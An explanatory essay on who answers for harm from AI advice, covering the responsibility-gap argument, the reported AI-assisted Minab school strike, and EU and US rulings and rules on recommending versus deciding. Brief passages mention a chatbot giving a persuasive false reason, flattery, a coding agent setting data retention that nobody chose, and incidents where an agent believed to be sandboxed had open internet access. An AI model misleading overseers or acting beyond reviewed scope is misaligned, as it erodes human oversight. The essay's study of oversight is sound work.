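
Some philosophers think that, for certain harms, there will be nobody left to blame. Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it well enough.
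3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does, even where people feel that somebody should be.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an aircraft that chooses its own targets deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and they couldn't foresee this choice. The commanding officer didn't order it. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for deaths like these, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

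Critics mostly attack the first premise. If a hospital's ranker is wrong five times in 100, the hospital can't predict which recommendations will be bad, but it can predict about 500 bad ones in 10,000 deliveries. It knows the risk and controls whether to take it, as the owner of a dangerous dog does. The hospital is to blame if it takes an unreasonable risk. If the risk is reasonable and the hospital has taken proper care, the late delivery is an accident with no one to blame, as some accidents have always been.

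Others deny that machines created the difficulty. In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which dozens of officials each contribute a little to a bad policy and it can be hard to find anyone to blame for the whole. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would guarantee that somebody answers for the harm, but it wouldn't make that officer guilty of it, so it doesn't solve the problem if the argument is that nobody is guilty.

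The reply about accidents covers most cases. It fits less well when the harm comes from something that would count as a fault in a person, such as flattery or carelessness, and that no designer chose or could reasonably have expected.

### Does the gap arise for advice?

Sparrow's argument concerned weapons that choose and attack their own targets. With an advisory system, a person reads the output and decides. The second premise then looks false, because the clerk can prevent any particular booking. If the clerk has the time, information, alternatives and authority to refuse, somebody can usually answer for the decision.

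When those conditions fail, responsibility tends to shift to someone else. A clerk who has time to check fewer than half of the recommendations isn't to blame for missing a mistake among the rest, but whoever set that workload may be. The clerk may still get the blame, though. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

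A reviewer can also approve a choice without noticing it. In an example from Cheong and colleagues, a coding agent adds a feature to a program and in doing so sets how long the program keeps users' personal data. A developer approves the whole change, and possibly nobody has made that choice deliberately. Cheong and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which choices an agent must refer to a person, keeping each change small enough to review, and recording who approved what.

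A small gap in responsibility remains. Suppose the designers tested a chatbot carefully, the hospital deployed it sensibly and the manager questioned its advice, but the chatbot still gave a persuasive and false reason for sending the van. We would blame a human consultant who did this, but here there may be nobody to blame. The designers still have a duty to find out what happened and fix it.

### The school in Minab

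On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts are higher. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a figure of over 170.

Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as a program that combines intelligence from many sources, can suggest targets and helps staff rank ways of hitting them. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the user orders the strike. As these accounts describe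 it, Maven is a very fast advisory system.

The building had once been part of a naval base. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a legitimate military target, although satellite images showed that it had been separate from the base since about 2016 and had bright paint and playgrounds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, using a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited a CNN report that senior officers had ignored warnings that their intelligence was years out of date.

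Press accounts disagree about the part AI played. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compiled the target list. They thought software would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it sped up decisions based on that intelligence and left less opportunity to verify it. O'Connor cites reports that blame a combination of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, because relying too much on a machine is also a human failure.

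We can't tell from speed alone whether reviewers had a real chance to catch the mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 100 reviewers dividing them up could have spent more than two hours on each. Albergotti also reports that people would normally have checked the targets in the day or two beforehand. We would need to know how many reviewers there were and what they could see.

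Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, 2026). He also said the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's limits, according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a reprint from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

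The fact that a human made the decision doesn't settle who is to blame. By Hart and Honoré's standard, a commander's choice relieves those who supplied the advice of responsibility only if the choice was informed. A commander who saw a naval facility where there was a school was badly misinformed, but that ignorance is a poor excuse if the commander had also received warnings to check the intelligence. Palantir's statement is about fault, but software can help cause a death by passing on a wrong label even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

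If the press accounts are right, Minab is closer to Thompson's problem of many hands than to a clear case of a responsibility gap. A column in Governance Now, *When algorithms decide and children die*, names the programmer, the analysts and the commanders as possible culprits and warns that responsibility spreads among them. The analyst had knowledge but no control, the commanders had control and had reportedly been warned, and the people in charge of the databases had known about their defects since at least 2020, when government auditors reported them.

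Few official findings are public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault for the Iran school strike, probably because of an intelligence error. Members of Congress demanded the full findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. In September, heise online's *UN* (2026) reported that the United Nations regarded the strike as a war crime and attributed it to outdated target data.

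Nobody has publicly established whether Maven recommended the school or only displayed an entry from the old list, whether Claude processed any document about it, or whether commanders requested the optional check known as target vetting. Some of this may be impossible to find out. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about a different airstrike, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been involved. If the same is true of Minab, investigators may find out who ignored a warning without learning what the software contributed.

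## How law and oversight separate recommending from deciding

When software recommends and a person decides, the law may treat the recommendation as advice, as a regulated product or as a decision itself. Under EU data protection law, the treatment depends on how strongly people rely on the output. A US court asked whether employers had handed over part of their hiring work. The treatment of medical software in the United States depends partly on whether a doctor can check the reasoning. Under the EU's AI Act, the system's purpose matters.

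### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

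OQ complained to the Hesse state data protection authority, lost, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the hospital's terms, SCHUFA was only a forecaster, because it predicted repayment and left the rest to the lender.

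The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that too low a score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

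The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain the scoring but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The court therefore declined to treat the score as a mere "preparatory act".

As a result, EU law prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law on scoring because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court for it to decide whether a German exemption applies.

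In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can find out about such a score, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. For the hospital's ranker, a similar explanation would be that the helicopter would have come first if V had been above 6,667. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

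Under the SCHUFA ruling, a forecaster's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a decision if a bank follows it, but only information if a landlord treats it as one fact among many. SCHUFA may not know how each customer uses its scores. The forecaster's motives don't matter, so the scores of the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also count as decisions if a bank followed them.

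### Screening software as an employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

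The main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a program recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 180 of 1,000 older applicants. The older applicants' success rate is 18 per cent, which is 60 per cent of the younger applicants' rate of 30 per cent. This could happen even if the program never sees anyone's age, for example because it favours recent graduates. The difference alone doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify the practice.

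Workday objected that it wasn't the employer. The plaintiffs replied that it was the employers' agent, and Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the relevant statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

In US law generally, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. This definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the possible agent in this case is Workday, not its software. Workday could be an agent even if its software failed every test for agency that computer scientists have proposed.

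In July 2024 the court let the claims go ahead. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates and moving others forward. It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates for employers. Mobley alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin also reasoned that treating decisions by software differently from decisions by people could gut discrimination law.

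A program that sends out rejections is plainly doing the employer's hiring work, while one that only stores applications for a recruiter to read is not. Ranking is harder to classify. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking has eliminated the other 480 people even though the program rejected no one.

One disputed point in the court's order of 16 May 2025, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), was whether Workday "recommends" applicants at all. The order gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, and people who could be eligible can now receive notice of the lawsuit and choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts their number in the millions. Workday can present further evidence after the two sides have exchanged documents and testimony, according to Bloomberg Government's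 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. On 6 March the court allowed the age claims to continue. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". The rulings so far decide only which claims can proceed, not whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

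### Lists, single answers and time to check them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that help health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from three weeks earlier. It isn't binding, but it tells developers what to expect. To be exempt, a program must meet four conditions:

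- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Some of these conditions have little to do with how much the software decides. A program that examines mammograms is a device even if its suggestions are tentative, and so is a program that gives its recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

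A program that lists or ranks treatments can be exempt from the FDA's device rules, but one that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not qualify. However, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions for exemption. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics had said the old approach forced developers to invent a choice even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

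Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, so a program that gives only one recommendation is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't explain how to tell when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

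A list of diagnoses probably does not protect a doctor's judgement better than a single diagnosis. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone.

The condition that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation is more demanding. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the program uses, how they built and tested it, and which patients the test data covered. It also recommends that the program alert the doctor when information is missing from the patient's record. The doctor could then notice, for instance, that the developers tested the program only on younger patients.

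The FDA also doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons, and people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. For example, the FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. Likewise, it treats a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain more leniently than one for back injuries that may need immediate treatment.

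This approach concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It doesn't establish whether doctors review anything. A program can display excellent reasons, but a doctor whose employer allows two minutes per patient may not have time to review them.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers systems that advise as well as those that act. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), includes outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A system must also *infer* how to produce its outputs, so the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote. The hospital's ranker uses a typed-in table and a fixed formula, so it might not count as an AI system, whereas a neural network trained on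 ten years of bookings would, even if it gave the same recommendations.

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are regulated products, safety components of such products, or systems whose purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, credit and law enforcement. The list includes dispatching emergency services, so a program that prioritizes ambulances could be high-risk, though one for routine vaccine deliveries probably wouldn't be.

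Having a person approve the output does not remove a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons in the draft that a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome" of a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes its four alternative grounds. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do a preparatory task for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* lists summarising documents, organising information and detecting duplicates among the supporting tasks that may qualify.

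Running before a person decides isn't enough to make software "preparatory" here, since every recommendation does that. SCHUFA's score also came before the lender's decision, but the CJEU declined to treat it as preparatory because lenders relied on it so heavily. The draft guidelines similarly deny the exemption to functions whose output materially influences an individual case. In hiring, removing duplicate applications could qualify, but ranking the rest would be much harder to defend.

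Under the draft, developers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. Suppose a company sells an ambulance service one program that lists vehicles, another that predicts arrival times and a third that ranks the options. The three count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions. A developer who claims the exemption must still document the reasons and register the system in an EU database.

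Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover much of what the hospital's clerk needs to have a real choice, but they set no minimum time per decision.

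These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of a listed purpose, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, or as the product itself | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to release systems before the relevant date and then change them as little as possible.

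The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What an inspector would need to see

Dividing a system's operations into describing, simulating, selecting and acting is useful for inspection because each can go wrong in its own way, though these laws don't make that division.

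When a program lists options, the inspector needs to know which ones are missing. Two people can list the options independently, and the inspector can then estimate the total with a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one person finds 12, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is still missing. The inspector can then compare the program's list with those 14. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same unusual options, as they easily might. The inspector should also ask for a record of every option the program removed and the rule it applied.

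An inspector checking the forecaster needs enough results to compare with its predictions. Suppose it gives each van a 0.90 chance of arriving on time, and eight of the last ten did. An accurate forecaster would see a result that bad or worse about a quarter of the time. If 80 of the last 100 arrived on time, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate forecaster would see a result that bad or worse only about once in 500 times.

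However, the hospital has results only for the vehicles it sends. To check the forecasts for the others, it could sometimes send its second choice when a delay would do no harm, picking those days at random so that the weather doesn't distort the comparison.

For the ranker, the inspector needs to find out what the standard is, who set it and whether the staff can see it. If the standard came from training, the inspector has to test the network for it, for example by submitting two job applications that differ only in the year of graduation. The inspector should also ask what the developers rewarded during training.

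The inspector should first check what the dispatcher has permission to do. A spending limit of 500 prevents it from booking a helicopter, whatever the ranker recommends. The inspector must also test the system's connections rather than trust a description of them. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described an isolated simulation, but the internet connection was open.

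The second check is whether the hospital can undo an action, and until when. Some actions become irreversible in stages. The hospital can recall a van at small cost, but it can't recover the fare for a helicopter that has taken off, and it may have to throw away vaccines that have been out of the refrigerator too long.

An inspector who finds no dispatcher should still look for one elsewhere. If another company's software reads the ranker's screen and makes bookings from it, the inspector will learn very little from the ranker's own permissions.

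### Autonomy or influence

Lawmakers could regulate a system based on its autonomy (how much it can do without a person) or its influence on the outcome. The four rules combine these criteria in different ways.

| Rule | What matters most | Effect of leaving the final decision to a person |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after SCHUFA | How strongly the decision-maker relies on the output | The output can still be a decision |
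| US discrimination law, in *Mobley* | Whether employers delegated a hiring function | The software company may still be an agent |
| FDA guidance | Whether a professional can review the basis | Necessary for the exemption, but not enough |
| AI Act, for listed purposes | What the system is for | None by itself |

Autonomy is easier to check because an inspector can read a system's permissions before anyone uses it and rate the system on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Strict rules for autonomous systems also focus on the systems that can do damage before anyone can react. Such rules leave people free to seek advice from software, as people already do from books and consultants, and keep a person involved who can be held responsible for the result.

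This approach is weak because a company can reduce a system's autonomy on paper by adding an approval click. A clerk who must approve a booking every four minutes satisfies the rule, but may approve the same bad bookings an automatic system would have made.

Regulating by influence covers that clerk's recommendations and protects people like OQ, who suffer the same loss whether a computer refuses the loan or a bank employee copies the computer's answer. But influence is harder to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 60 per cent of them without seeing the scores, the scores account for only 35 percentage points. The CJEU relied on how often low scores led to refusal and didn't require this comparison. A bank could make the comparison by hiding the scores for a random sample of applications, though those applicants might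 get worse decisions.

Another objection is that regulating systems by their influence on decisions penalises good advice, because people have most reason to follow an accurate system. It does, but people who have learned to trust a system are also less likely to catch its rare mistakes. A stronger objection is that this approach may be unfair to the developer, who may have sold a tool as one source of information and can't see that a customer follows it every time. The rules could address this by placing some duties on the customer, as the AI Act does.

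A system's influence on a decision is a better basis than its autonomy for deciding who should receive an explanation and a chance to appeal. A rejected applicant needs both, whether the software sent the rejection or a recruiter followed its ranking. Autonomy is the better basis for choosing technical safeguards, such as spending limits and stop buttons, because these work only on systems that can act. Using a single threshold for both purposes would either leave influential advice unregulated or impose technical safeguards on systems that only give advice.

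On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. The compact is still a proposal, and much will depend on how countries define control, because the hospital's overworked clerk would already meet a definition that requires only a person's approval.
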